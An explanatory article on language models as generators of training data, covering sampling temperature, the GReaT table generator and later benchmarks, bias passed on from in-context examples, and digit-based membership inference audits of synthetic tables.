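# Language Models as Generators of Training Data: Tables, Text Classification, Annotation, Judging and Model Collapse

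## What it means to train on data made by a language model

Synthetic data is data that a model produces, rather than data recorded from people or the world. For most of the history of machine learning, people wrote the training texts, filled in the survey forms, and marked thousands of examples with the right answers. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do a growing part of that work. One model, the generator, produces the data, and another, the downstream model, learns from it. The two can differ in size and purpose. For example, a chatbot with tens of billions of parameters might write the training examples for a small model that only sorts hotel reviews into good and bad.

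### How a language model produces text

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens. The most probable next token is "all", at 0.44. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If it draws "all", the model then assigns "the" a probability of 0.77. Repeating this a few hundred times can produce a full document, such as a hotel review.

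The program draws each token at random, so the same request yields a different text each time, which lets a model fill a whole dataset. How much the texts differ depends on a setting called temperature. The network first computes a raw score for each token (in the textbook's example, 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5). The program divides each score by the temperature, then converts the results to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total.

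| Temperature | "all" | "the" | "your" | "that" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

At a temperature of 1 the token "that" turns up 8 times in 100 draws, at 0.5 only twice, and at 0.1 almost never. Lowering the temperature therefore makes rare cases, the tail of the distribution, even rarer before a second model is trained on the data. But at a temperature of 1 the model produces some very odd sentences, because a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, most of them wrong in any given place, and although each of these is unlikely, together they come up often enough to matter.

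In-context prompting, one of two common ways to steer a generator towards the data one wants, means putting a few examples in the prompt and asking for more like them. This leaves the model's weights, the numbers set during training, unchanged. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the examples mostly convey the task and the output format, and even examples with wrong answers can help, which is a reason not to expect too much of them.

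Fine-tuning changes the weights. It is the same procedure as pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of web text, except that the dataset is much smaller and better (*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, 2025). At each position in the text, the training program takes the probability the model gave to the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is about 0.8 if the probability was 0.44 and about 2.5 if it was 0.08. A model fine-tuned on ten thousand real reviews by hotel guests will write more like those guests.

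### Four things a model can supply

Suppose a travel site wants a program that separates favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, and has an LLM at hand.

The site can ask a language model for whole examples. It might request a short review by a guest who disliked the hotel, then store the result with the label "negative". Both the input and the label are synthetic, and the site chose the label before the model wrote the review. The same approach works for table rows that record a guest's age, length of stay and bill.

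If the site already has 50,000 real reviews and nobody to read them, it needs only labels. Attaching labels to existing items is called annotation. The site can give the model a review followed by "The sentiment of this review is" and compare the probabilities the model assigns to "positive" and "negative" as the next token. Because guests wrote the reviews, any mistakes the model makes are in the labels.

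A model can also judge text written by a person or another model. Suppose the site is building a program that answers complaints. The program drafts two replies to each complaint, and a second LLM, acting as judge, picks the better one. Pairs of one chosen and one rejected reply are standard training data for chatbots, and Jurafsky and Martin note that either people or another LLM may do the choosing.

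Lastly, a language model can produce unlabeled text in bulk for pretraining a new language model, such as millions of pages of travel advice or paraphrases of existing web pages about hotels. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), even medium-sized models can usefully enlarge a pretraining corpus by rewording its existing text. The paper lists Nemotron-CC among the popular corpora that include synthetic text.

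In practice, these cases differ in how much of the data comes from the real world. If a real review is mislabelled, a person can still check the label against what the guest wrote, but a wholly generated review has no original to check against.

### Why people want it

The obvious reason to train on data made by a language model is cost. Large crowds of paid or volunteer writers used to produce the instruction data that teaches chatbots to follow requests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the shift to model-written instructions and reports that training on Unnatural Instructions, an early and somewhat noisy synthetic collection, gave results comparable to training on carefully curated human data.

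Sometimes very little human data exists. *AI for Monitoring and Classifying Data Used in Research Literature* (2026) aimed to build a model that finds mentions of datasets in research papers, but had few hand-labelled examples, largely from work on forced displacement. It used these as seeds for a GPT model, which wrote further examples about health, education, agriculture and the environment. Each prompt specified the type of mention to produce. Rare classes are a milder version of the same problem. If only 20 reviews in 10,000 mention bed bugs, a classifier has very little to learn from, and a generator can write 500 more in an afternoon.

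Synthetic data can also help protect privacy. Hospitals cannot hand out patient records, and *A Comparative Study of Open-Source Libraries for Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025) gives health care as a field where researchers use artificial records instead. But Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, cite work showing that generators can memorise personal details and expose them in their output. The claim in *Reflections and New Directions* that synthetic data retains no personally identifiable information is therefore too strong as a general rule.

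### Train on synthetic, test on real

The usual way to test generated data is to train a model on it and measure how well that model does on real data. In an example with invented numbers, the travel site has 3,000 real reviews labelled by people and sets aside 1,000 of them for testing. A classifier trained on the other 2,000 gets 910 of the test reviews right, or 91%. An identical classifier trained on 2,000 generated reviews gets 860 right, or 86%, so at equal size, accuracy is five percentage points lower with synthetic data. But generated reviews are cheap, so the site makes 20,000 of them, and a third classifier trained on those reaches 90%. Both comparisons are fair, the first as a measure of the data's quality per example and the second as a measure of what a buyer gets for the money.

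The test reviews have to be real. If the site tested the second classifier on more reviews from the same generator, the classifier might score 97%, because the training and test data would share the generator's patterns.

A classifier can have high overall accuracy and still fail on a rare topic. If 20 of the 1,000 test reviews concern bed bugs and the classifier gets every one of them wrong, those errors lower its accuracy by only two percentage points. Researchers can also examine the generated data directly, for instance by measuring its fidelity, which is how closely its statistical distribution matches that of the real data. Zhang and colleagues find that most studies measure only downstream performance, and that direct measures are less developed.

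### Simulated players in a hotel game

*Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2026), a study with real hotel reviews, shows both what the method can do and what an accuracy score does not measure. The task is to predict how people decide when someone is trying to persuade them. Data on such decisions is hard to collect because it requires a purpose-built app and legal clearance, and participants stop paying attention.

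The game has ten rounds. In each, a computer-controlled travel agent has seven scored reviews of a hotel and shows the player one of them. The player then goes to the hotel or stays at home. The agent gains whenever the player goes. The player gains by going to a good hotel, one with an average score of at least 8, or by avoiding a bad one. Six agents use different strategies. One always shows the best review, while an honest one shows the best review of a good hotel and the worst review of a bad one. A player who meets the same agent repeatedly can learn whether to trust it.

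The researchers had the decisions of 210 people. They tested on 100 of them and kept up to 110 others for training, repeating this with 50 random selections. They then had LLMs play in place of people, with the same hotels and agents, and opened each prompt with one of eight short personas, such as "Behave like an optimistic person." The reviews were real, but the LLMs made the decisions. The predictor trained on these decisions was an LSTM, a small neural network of an older type.

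Trained on 64 simulated players from Alibaba's Qwen-2-72B, the predictor got 77.1% of the real people's decisions right. With 512, fewer than five for each of the 110 human players, it beat the same predictor trained on the humans, and with 4,096 it reached 79.1%. The simulated players also cost far less than the human ones.

The predictor's performance depended heavily on which model generated the players. With players from Meta's small Llama-3-8B, it stayed at about 72% however many were used. It reached around 76.5% when trained on a crude baseline, whose simulated players ignored everything earlier in the game and reacted only to how favourable the current review sounded. Three of the five LLMs produced worse training data than this baseline. Someone with no human data could not have known that Qwen was the best choice. Predictions tended to be better when the simulated players reacted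 to the previous two rounds more like people did, for example after a glowing review had turned out to describe a bad hotel.

These results measure accuracy, the share of right answers. The simulated data did worse on calibration, the match between a model's stated probabilities and what happens. If a well-calibrated model predicts each of 100 decisions with 80% confidence, it should be right on about 80. Researchers measure the mismatch with expected calibration error. They group predictions by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model is 90% confident on 100 decisions and right on 75, and 60% confident on another 100 and right on 55. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error is 0.10.

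Every predictor trained only on players simulated by one of the five off-the-shelf LLMs had a larger calibration error than the predictor trained on people. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to "systematic but artificial regularities" in the simulated choices. The large amount of simulated data lets the predictor learn the broad pattern of human behaviour, but simulated players also follow patterns that people don't, and these affect the predictor's confidence.

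Training on human and simulated players together gave better accuracy and calibration than training on the human players alone. The researchers then improved Llama-3-8B, their worst generator, by fine-tuning it on the games of the 110 people. A predictor trained on the players it then generated did better still, reaching 80.1% accuracy. Adding the 110 people's own games to the predictor's training set did not change accuracy, but cut the calibration error from 0.15 to 0.08.

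These generators date from 2023 and 2024, and models have improved a great deal since, but newer models may still have the same weakness. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reviews earlier work on simulated survey respondents and notes that their averages can resemble human averages even where the variation between answers, or the pattern within subgroups, does not. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (November 2026) compares eight LLMs with ten of what it calls decision models, which are a different kind of model. In classic economic games, the LLMs were better at giving the most common human answer, while the best decision models came closer to the full spread of human answers.

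A good result on one task does not carry over to the next either. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) estimates how many human records an ordinary algorithm needs to predict as well as an LLM that has seen none of them. For the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American households, this number varied widely between variables.

### Errors that travel

Miscalibration matters most when one model's output becomes another model's input, as it does with generated training data. Suppose the travel site's generator almost never writes a complaint about hidden fees. The classifier trained on its reviews then has few examples of such complaints, and marks many of the real ones as favourable. The site uses this classifier to label its 50,000 stored reviews, and trains a new model on those labels as if they were correct. By then nobody can easily tell where the mistake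 came from, and no guest has had a chance to correct it. Researchers worry about longer chains of this kind, and Zhang and colleagues warn of "model collapse", in which models that train repeatedly on generated text gradually lose skills.

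## Generating table rows: the GReaT method and what followed

Hospitals, banks and statistical offices keep much of their data in tables. In 2022 researchers in Tübingen and Munich proposed a simple way to generate such data with a language model. Their method, GReaT (Generation of Realistic Tabular data), writes each row of a table as a sentence, fine-tunes the model on these sentences, and converts the new sentences it produces back into rows. They describe it in *Language Models are Realistic Tabular Data Generators* (Borisov, Seßler and colleagues, 2023).

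Most neural table generators before GReaT came from image research and worked only on numbers. To use one, an analyst has to convert every category into numbers, rescale the columns and fill in missing values. Numbering occupations from 1 to 14 gives them an order they don't have, and the column names are lost. A network trained only on these numbers has to learn from the table that few 19-year-olds hold a doctorate, whereas a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about doctorates.

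### From a row to a sentence and back

Adult Income is a US census dataset of 32,561 people that researchers use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. An example row, cut to four columns, has age 39, education Bachelors, occupation Adm-clerical (administrative and clerical work) and income ≤50K.

GReaT writes each cell as the column name, the word "is" and the value, so a row becomes "Age is 39, Education is Bachelors, Occupation is Adm-clerical, Income is ≤50K". It treats Income, the column a downstream model will later predict, like any other column. It keeps numbers as digits and can write a missing value as the word "Missing".

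Next, GReaT shuffles each row's clauses into a random order. This row might become "Education is Bachelors, Income is ≤50K, Age is 39, Occupation is Adm-clerical".

Then comes fine-tuning. Borisov and colleagues used GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, in a version with 355 million parameters and a smaller one with 82 million. Such a model is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each token from the ones before it. The probability of a whole sentence *t*, made of tokens *w*₁ to *w*ⱼ, is therefore a product:

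*p*(*t*) = *p*(*w*₁) × *p*(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × … × *p*(*w*ⱼ | *w*₁, …, *w*ⱼ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Fine-tuning raises this product across all the rows. In the shuffled sentence, the model has already read that the person has a bachelor's degree and earns at most $50,000 when it reaches "Age is", so at that point it learns how age depends on education and income.

To generate a row, the user supplies the start of a sentence, such as "Income is >50K," and the fine-tuned model writes the rest, perhaps "Education is Masters, Age is 45, Occupation is Exec-managerial". In their experiments, the researchers always started with a value from the column to be predicted. They set the temperature to 0.7, since lower temperatures produce fewer malformed rows, though also fewer rare values.

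Finally, a pattern-matching program reads the values, such as 45, Masters, Exec-managerial and >50K, back into the table. Occasionally the model combines two category names into one that doesn't exist in the dataset, such as the occupation "Adm-managerial". The program discards these invalid rows, which made up less than 1% of the output.

### Why shuffle the columns?

A language model can only continue a text, so it predicts each column in a table row from the columns before it. If the order is always age, education, income, it learns *p*(age), *p*(education | age) and *p*(income | age, education). It then can't fill in an age for a high earner with a master's degree, because age always came first in training and the model never had to predict it from the other columns.

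But the same joint distribution can be split up in any order:

*p*(age, education, income) = *p*(age) × *p*(education | age) × *p*(income | age, education)

= *p*(income) × *p*(education | income) × *p*(age | income, education)

The user needs the last factor on the second line. Training on shuffled rows exposes the model to all the orders, so it learns the factors of each. The four-column row above has 24 possible orders, and education and income come first in four of them. One training sentence in six therefore trains the model to predict age and occupation from education and income. The model learns to predict from any other set of columns in the same way, so one fine-tuned model can fill in whatever cells are missing, or write extra rows for a rare group, without further training. CTGAN, the leading generator at the time, could condition on only one column, which had to be categorical.

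The two products above are equal for the true distribution, but training does not guarantee that they are equal for a network that estimates each factor separately.

### How good were the rows?

Borisov and colleagues tested GReaT on six real datasets, ranging from 954 travel customers to 101,766 hospital records of people with diabetes. They compared it with three generators:

- CTGAN trains two networks against each other, one that makes rows and one that tries to tell them from real ones.
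- TVAE learns to compress rows into a short code and expand them again, then expands random codes into new rows.
- CopulaGAN is CTGAN with a preliminary statistical step that gives the columns simpler distributions.

The first test was to train a model on synthetic data and test it on real data. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, classified 85.42% of the real Adult Income test cases correctly after training on GReaT's rows, and 85.93% after training on real rows. Training on rows from CTGAN, TVAE and CopulaGAN gave 83.53%, 83.48% and 80.46%. These gaps are larger than they look, because about three quarters of the people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less, and a program that always guessed "≤50K" would score about 76%. Training on real rows improved on that score by about ten points, and training on GReaT's rows improved on it by about half a point less.

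GReaT matched real data less closely on California Housing, where the task is to predict house prices and every column is numeric. The random forest had a mean squared error of 0.28 when trained on GReaT's rows and 0.21 when trained on real ones. With rows from TVAE, the best of the three rivals, the error was 0.35. When plotted on a map, though, GReaT's houses followed the outline of California well, while many of those generated by CTGAN and CopulaGAN fell outside the state.

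A second test measured fidelity with a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell generated rows from real ones. On a test set with equal numbers of both, guessing would be right 50% of the time. Averaged over the six datasets, the discriminator was right 69.57% of the time for GReaT and about 90% for each of the three rivals. GReaT's rows were therefore much harder to detect, but an ordinary random forest could still pick them out much better than chance. On the travel customers dataset, the smallest of the six, all three rivals produced rows that were harder to detect than GReaT's.

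A discriminator score also depends on the discriminator. In *LLM-as-a-Discriminator*, Slokom, Slokom and Kante (2026) gave language models 20-row tables and asked whether each was real. With Adult Income, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly identified every real table and every synthetic one from CTGAN or TVAE, while Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B called all of them real. With another census dataset, which stored its categories as number codes, Llama called every table synthetic, including the real ones. There were only about a dozen trials per combination, but the differences are large enough to show that a generator can look perfect because the discriminator can't tell real tables from synthetic ones, so scores are comparable only when they come from the same discriminator.

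GReaT was also slow to train. In the researchers' timing test, fine-tuning the larger model took over nine hours on two graphics cards, while each competing method trained in under three minutes.

### What pretraining and shuffling contribute

Borisov and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered, using the smaller model and four of the datasets. The table gives the discriminator's accuracy in per cent, where lower is better. HELOC is a dataset of home-equity credit lines.

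| Dataset | Full method | Without shuffling | Without pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 69.8 | 61.2 | 99.1 |
| HELOC | 68.3 | 79.2 | 99.5 |
| California Housing | 76.1 | 76.5 | 85.1 |
| Travel Customers | 85.7 | 61.6 | 63.0 |

On the first two datasets, the discriminator detected almost all the rows generated by a network of the same design that had not been pretrained on text. Pretraining also made the rows more useful as training data. The random forest's accuracy rose from 76.3% to 82.1% on HELOC and from 84.2% to 85.3% on Adult Income. The researchers suggest that the model uses what it learned in pretraining about the concepts in the columns. But on the travel customers dataset, pretraining made the rows easier to detect and less useful as training data.

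Shuffling the column order made the rows harder to tell from real ones on HELOC, easier on Adult Income and the travel customers dataset, and made almost no difference on California Housing. It also made the rows less useful for training on every dataset except HELOC, where they became slightly more useful. Learning every order is harder than learning one, so GReaT gives up some quality to be able to start a row from any columns.

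### Prompting instead of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning needs a reasonable number of rows, and a clinic studying a rare disease may have only 20. It can instead put those 20 in a prompt as in-context examples. Seedat, Huynh and colleagues used this approach with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Curated LLM* (2024, first released in 2023). Their prompt described the dataset and each column, listed the real rows, and asked for varied new rows with the same structure.

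A model used this way makes mistakes, particularly in the labels, so the researchers added a filter. They train a classifier on the few real rows and save copies of it at several stages of training. Each copy assigns a probability *p* to a generated row's label. The researchers average *p* across the copies and call the result confidence. They also average *p*(1 − *p*), which is high when the copies are uncertain. They discard a row only if both averages are low. Suppose three copies give a row's label probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05. The averages are 0.07 and 0.06, so the row is discarded because all three copies rated the label very unlikely. A row with probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.40 has averages of 0.45 and 0.25, so it is kept as a borderline case.

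Seedat and colleagues measured usefulness by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The table reports AUC as a percentage, on which guessing scores 50. It shows their results with 20 real rows for predicting deaths among Brazilian Covid-19 patients and for the Adult Income dataset.

| Classifier trained on | Covid-19 | Adult Income |
|---|---|---|
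| The 20 real rows | 68.5 | 77.5 |
| GPT-4's rows, unfiltered | 73.8 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4's rows, filtered | 73.9 | 71.5 |
| GReaT's rows, unfiltered | 57.4 | 67.0 |
| GReaT's rows, filtered | 66.5 | 77.3 |
| A large set of real rows | 74.4 | 84.2 |

GPT-4 used the records of 20 patients from the Covid-19 data to generate training data almost as good as the large real set. The gains were largest, on average, for groups with no patients among the 20. GPT-4 could write plausible records for these groups because its own training had included some information about the disease. When the researchers removed the descriptions and column names from the prompt, the AUC fell to about 66.

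On Adult Income, however, GPT-4's unfiltered rows were useless as training data with 20 example rows, and with 200 they gave an AUC of 41, which is worse than chance. Filtering improved them, but at every sample size it would have been better to train on the real rows alone. Across seven datasets and four sample sizes, filtered GPT-4 rows were the best synthetic data in 20 of 28 cases. With 200 real rows available, they were best on only three of the seven datasets, while the diffusion model TabDDPM and a filtered GReaT were best on two each. The share of rows the filter discarded was a good warning sign, because datasets with more discarded rows turned out to be worse.

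### Skewed examples give skewed rows

Seedat and colleagues drew their example rows at random from the real data, but in practice the available rows may all come from one hospital or one neighbourhood. Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, studied how such unrepresentative examples affect the generated rows. They prompted four open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with 20 to 100 example rows, varied the make-up of the examples, and generated 5,000 rows in each setting.

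They describe the output as a mixture of what the model would write without examples and what the examples show. In simplified form:

generated share ≈ (1 − α) × model's own share + α × share in the examples

Here α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the examples influence the output. Suppose a model without examples would make 10% of the people in a census table Black, half of the examples are of Black people, and α is 0.8. The generated table will then be about 42% Black. The researchers did not estimate α directly, but they found the linear relationship it implies. As they raised one racial group's share of the examples, its share of the generated rows rose linearly in all four models. The effect grew stronger with more examples, but more examples also make the output more like real data when they are representative.

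The models also copied relationships between columns. In one experiment, the prompt asked for equal numbers of men and women, but the examples linked being female with a high income. As the link grew stronger, the generated women's incomes rose, while the men's stayed about the same. In another, the researchers raised incomes in the examples for Black women and white men and lowered them for white women and Black men. The models reproduced this pattern, which a check of average income by sex or race alone could easily miss.

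Someone who contributes rows to a shared pool of examples could exploit this, for instance to make a downstream classifier treat one group unfairly while its overall accuracy stays high. Recasens and colleagues tried cleaning the examples and adding instructions to the prompt. Both reduced the disparities, but no single defence controlled every measure of fairness without making the data less useful.

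### Where language models stand in recent benchmarks

By 2025, diffusion models had begun competing with GReaT. These models learn to turn random noise into data by removing a little of the noise at a time. A diffusion model for tables works on all the columns of a row at once, so it needs no column order. SMOTE, a much older alternative from 2002, uses no neural network. It creates a new row by picking a point between two similar real rows. For example, a 30-year-old earning $40,000 and a 40-year-old earning $60,000 might yield a 34-year-old earning $48,000.

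Jiang, Simidjievski and Jamnik (2025), in *TabStruct*, compared 13 generators on 29 datasets. They argue that the usual test, which trains a classifier to predict one target column, can miss serious faults in the rest of the table. They call that test local utility and add a second, global utility. For each column, they train models to predict it from all the others, once on synthetic rows and once on real rows, and divide the synthetic-data score by the real-data score. They invert this ratio for numerical columns, which they score by error. Global utility is the average ratio over all columns. If a four-column table scores 0.98 for income, the target column, but 0.62, 0.50 and 0.50 for the rest, its local utility is 0.98 but its global utility is only 0.65.

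These are the results for the 23 real-world datasets. Scores are rescaled between the worst and best methods, so they show relative standing, and higher is better. "Single columns" measures how well each column's distribution matches the real one, and "column pairs" does the same for the relationships between two columns.

| Generator | Type | Single columns | Column pairs | Local utility | Global utility |
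|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMOTE | Interpolation | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| TabDiff | Diffusion | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| TabSyn | Diffusion | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| TabDDPM | Diffusion | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| TVAE | Autoencoder | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| CTGAN | Adversarial | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| GReaT | Language model | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

SMOTE is best for predicting the target, and diffusion models are best at preserving the table as a whole. GReaT does poorly on both, and on local utility it falls far behind CTGAN and TVAE, which it outperformed in its original paper. Jiang and colleagues blame the column order. A language model has to predict the early columns from little or nothing, whatever order it uses, and they think shuffling the columns does not fix this.

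There are other possible reasons for GReaT's low scores. The benchmark deliberately used hard datasets, since many generators get near-perfect scores on the popular ones. It also limited each generator to two hours per run, which probably hurt GReaT, which had needed nine. Another language-model generator, REaLTabFormer, has done much better, and it also writes rows piece by piece. *Synthesis Without Training* (Zhao, Raheem and colleagues, 2026) compared it with TabDiff on four datasets. Classifiers trained on REaLTabFormer's rows did slightly or clearly better than those trained on TabDiff's on three of the four, although TabDiff was better at relationships between columns on three. Four datasets are not many, but the result makes it hard to believe that column order alone explains GReaT's scores.

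The newest competitors are foundation models for tables, which train on many different tables before they are given the one to imitate. *TabFORGE* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents one that combines this pretraining with diffusion, and compares it with 22 other generators on 45 datasets. The model had the highest global utility, at 0.64 against 0.57 for TabSyn, and came second to SMOTE on local utility. GReaT was weak again, as were most of the other foundation models. Generators trained from scratch on each table took seven of the top ten places for global utility. TabFORGE and the global utility measure have the same lead author, so others need to confirm the model's narrow win on that measure.

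### Copied rows and familiar tables

SMOTE seems to partly copy its training data. The TabFORGE paper found that SMOTE's rows resembled the training rows more closely than did real rows that no generator had seen. Copying helps on most tests of quality, since a generator that simply returned the training data would score almost perfectly. But if the table is confidential, copying exposes the data that the synthetic rows were meant to protect.

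Large language models may also have an unfair advantage from seeing the test data during pretraining. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, cite earlier work showing that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised popular datasets word for word, including all of Iris, a standard teaching dataset of flower measurements. They then re-examined Tabula-8B, a language model fine-tuned on about four million tables to predict missing values. It did no better than always guessing the most common answer on 65 of 165 datasets. For some of its best results, its training data contained the test rows or the answers in another form.

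That study concerns prediction, but the same problem applies to generation. A model that seems to infer a whole population from 20 rows of a famous dataset may be recalling the other rows. To guard against this, Seedat and colleagues included four medical datasets that researchers can get only with permission. GPT-4 did well on those too, so memory can't be the main explanation. Its worst failure was on Adult Income, even though that is one of the most widely copied tables in machine learning. A generator trained from scratch on each table can't recall rows from earlier training, so leaked data should give language models an advantage in these comparisons. That makes GReaT's low ranking stronger evidence that it performs poorly.

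### Letting the model write the program

Two methods from 2026 use the language model differently. It writes a program, and the program generates the rows.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Creation begins with understanding*, call their version TabSSD. Software on the data owner's computer first fits decision trees that predict some columns of the table from others. The language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro in the main experiments, receives a summary of the trees' rules, but not the rows or column names. It then writes a Python program that specifies which columns to generate first and how each of the others should depend on them. The researchers request ten programs, run them locally and keep the best.

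For Adult Income, the chosen program starts with age, years of education and family relationship. It looks up the name of the degree from the years of education and estimates the remaining columns from those it has already filled. Anyone who reads Python can check and change these steps. A user worried about bias could, for example, stop the program from using a person's sex to choose an occupation.

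Across 12 datasets, TabSSD had the best average rank among ten methods on six measures of fidelity, usefulness and privacy risk. Its error in the correlations between columns was 3.9%, compared with 6.9% for TabDiff. A TabSSD run took 200 seconds on average without a graphics card. SMOTE was again very accurate and produced the rows closest to the real ones. GReaT could not handle four of the tables, because their rows were too long for its language model.

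Zhao and colleagues follow a similar plan with GENSCRIPT. Ordinary code summarises each column and the correlations between columns, an LLM proposes rules that the rows should obey, and a coding agent writes the generator. Building the generator took under two minutes per dataset. The Adult Income dataset records education twice, as a degree and as a number, and only 16 pairings of the two are possible. Every trained generator in the comparison produced some impossible pairs, while GENSCRIPT produced none because the rule was written into its program.

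GENSCRIPT was much worse at regularities that nobody had written down. It came last of four methods on relationships between columns in every dataset, and on one with seven classes to predict, a classifier trained on its rows scored an AUC of 47, slightly worse than guessing. It probably did so much worse than TabSSD because its language model works from a table of correlations, which describes only two columns at a time, while a decision tree can record that income depends on a combination of age, education and occupation.

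## Whether generated tables reveal the records behind them

A hospital that shares generated rows in place of patient records has to be sure that the rows don't reveal those records. The usual check is the distance to the closest record. For each generated row, a program finds the most similar row in the training data and measures the distance between the two, which is zero if the generated row is an exact copy.

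Borisov and colleagues used this check on GReaT, their method of fine-tuning a language model on rows written as sentences. They calculated the distance between two rows by adding up the differences in the numerical columns and counting 1 for every category that didn't match. On California Housing, the distances for GReaT's rows looked much like those for real houses held back for testing, so they concluded that the model was writing new rows rather than copying old ones. They still urged data owners to make sure that nobody could be re-identified before sharing anything.

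*Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) relies on the check more heavily. It presents a generator that works from as few as 30 example rows, and infers from the lack of distances near zero that no individual records leak. *ReMIA* (2026) describes a stricter version, which compares each training record's distance to the nearest generated row with its distance to the nearest held-out real row. If the generated row is closer for well over 50% of the training records, the generator is probably leaking.

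### Far apart in value, almost the same in digits

All these versions treat a number as a quantity, but a language model writes it as a string of digits. Suppose a bank's training data include a 47-year-old customer with savings of 18352.64, and the generator produces two rows. The table compares each row with the real record. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another.

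| Generated row | Numerical distance | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Age 47, savings 98352.64 | 0 + 80,000 = 80,000 | 1 |
| Age 46, savings 18401.17 | 1 + 48.53 = 49.53 | 1 + 5 = 6 |

The first row is far from the real customer in value, so the usual distance check doesn't flag it. But its savings figure differs from the customer's in only one digit, and if digits were random, the last six would match by chance one time in a million. The second row is much closer in value, but any decent generator might produce it for a middle-aged customer with modest savings. Programs normally rescale the columns before measuring distance, but that wouldn't change which row is closer here.

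### An attack that compares digits

*When Tables Leak* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases a privacy audit on this observation. The audit uses membership inference, working out whether a given record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. Knowing that someone's record is in a table of HIV clinic patients, for example, reveals a diagnosis.

The attacker in this audit has only the released rows and a record to test, and knows nothing about the generator. A program converts the record and the generated rows to strings and finds the smallest edit distance between the record and any row. The smaller this distance, the more likely the record was in the training data.

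AUC, which measured classifiers in the previous section, here measures the attack. The AUC is the chance that a random training record has a smaller distance than a random record the generator never saw, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three training records have distances of 1, 4 and 6, and three unseen records have distances of 3, 7 and 8. The training record has the smaller distance in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.78.

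Ward and colleagues first tested generators that work from examples in a prompt. These were two language models and TabPFN-v2, a network trained on tables. They drew 32, 64 or 128 example rows from each of 35 public datasets, asked for the same number of new rows, and ran each combination three times. They then used the attack to try to distinguish the example rows from an equal number of other rows. The last column gives the share of example rows that the attack could identify with no false alarms.

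| Generator | Average AUC | AUC, 20 worst runs | Identified without false alarms, 20 worst runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.63 | 0.97 | 64% |
| TabPFN-v2 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.54 | 0.60 | 1% |

The 0.97 comes from the worst 20 of some 300 runs, which will always look bad, but luck can't account for it because the same selection gave only 0.60 for GPT-4o-mini. With TabPFN-v2 and 128 rows from Moneyball, a baseball statistics dataset, the attack identified every example row, while attacks based on numerical distance failed. Writing digits one at a time can't have caused TabPFN-v2's leaks, because it works with numbers, and the paper offers no separate explanation for them.

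The paper also concludes that larger models leak more, but the evidence for this is weak. The size of GPT-4o-mini is not public, and TabPFN-v2, which is small enough to run on one graphics card, leaked more than GPT-4o-mini.

For generators trained on the table itself, the researchers used five datasets and released as many generated rows as there were training rows. They also trained classifiers on these rows and tested them on real ones.

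| Generator | Attack's AUC | Downstream classifier's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| REaLTabFormer | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| GReaT | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| TVAE | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| CTGAN | 0.49 | 0.85 |

REaLTabFormer produced the most useful rows but also leaked the most, even though its training procedure uses the distance to the closest record to guard against copying. Ward and colleagues suspect that usefulness and leakage are linked, because some language models may produce lightly altered training rows instead of learning the overall distribution. But TVAE, which doesn't write text, was nearly as useful as REaLTabFormer, and this attack found no leak in it.

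### What makes leakage worse

The prompted models copied more when they were given fewer example rows. Llama's average AUC fell from 0.67 with 32 examples to 0.62 with 64 and 0.60 with 128, and the other two prompted models showed the same trend. This is a drawback because prompting is most attractive when real rows are scarce.

Long strings of digits also made the attack more successful. The researchers trained REaLTabFormer on simulated tables and added ten-digit columns one at a time. The attack's success rose until each row had about 100 digits, then levelled off. A table full of account numbers, timestamps and exact sums of money is therefore riskier than one that records age in years.

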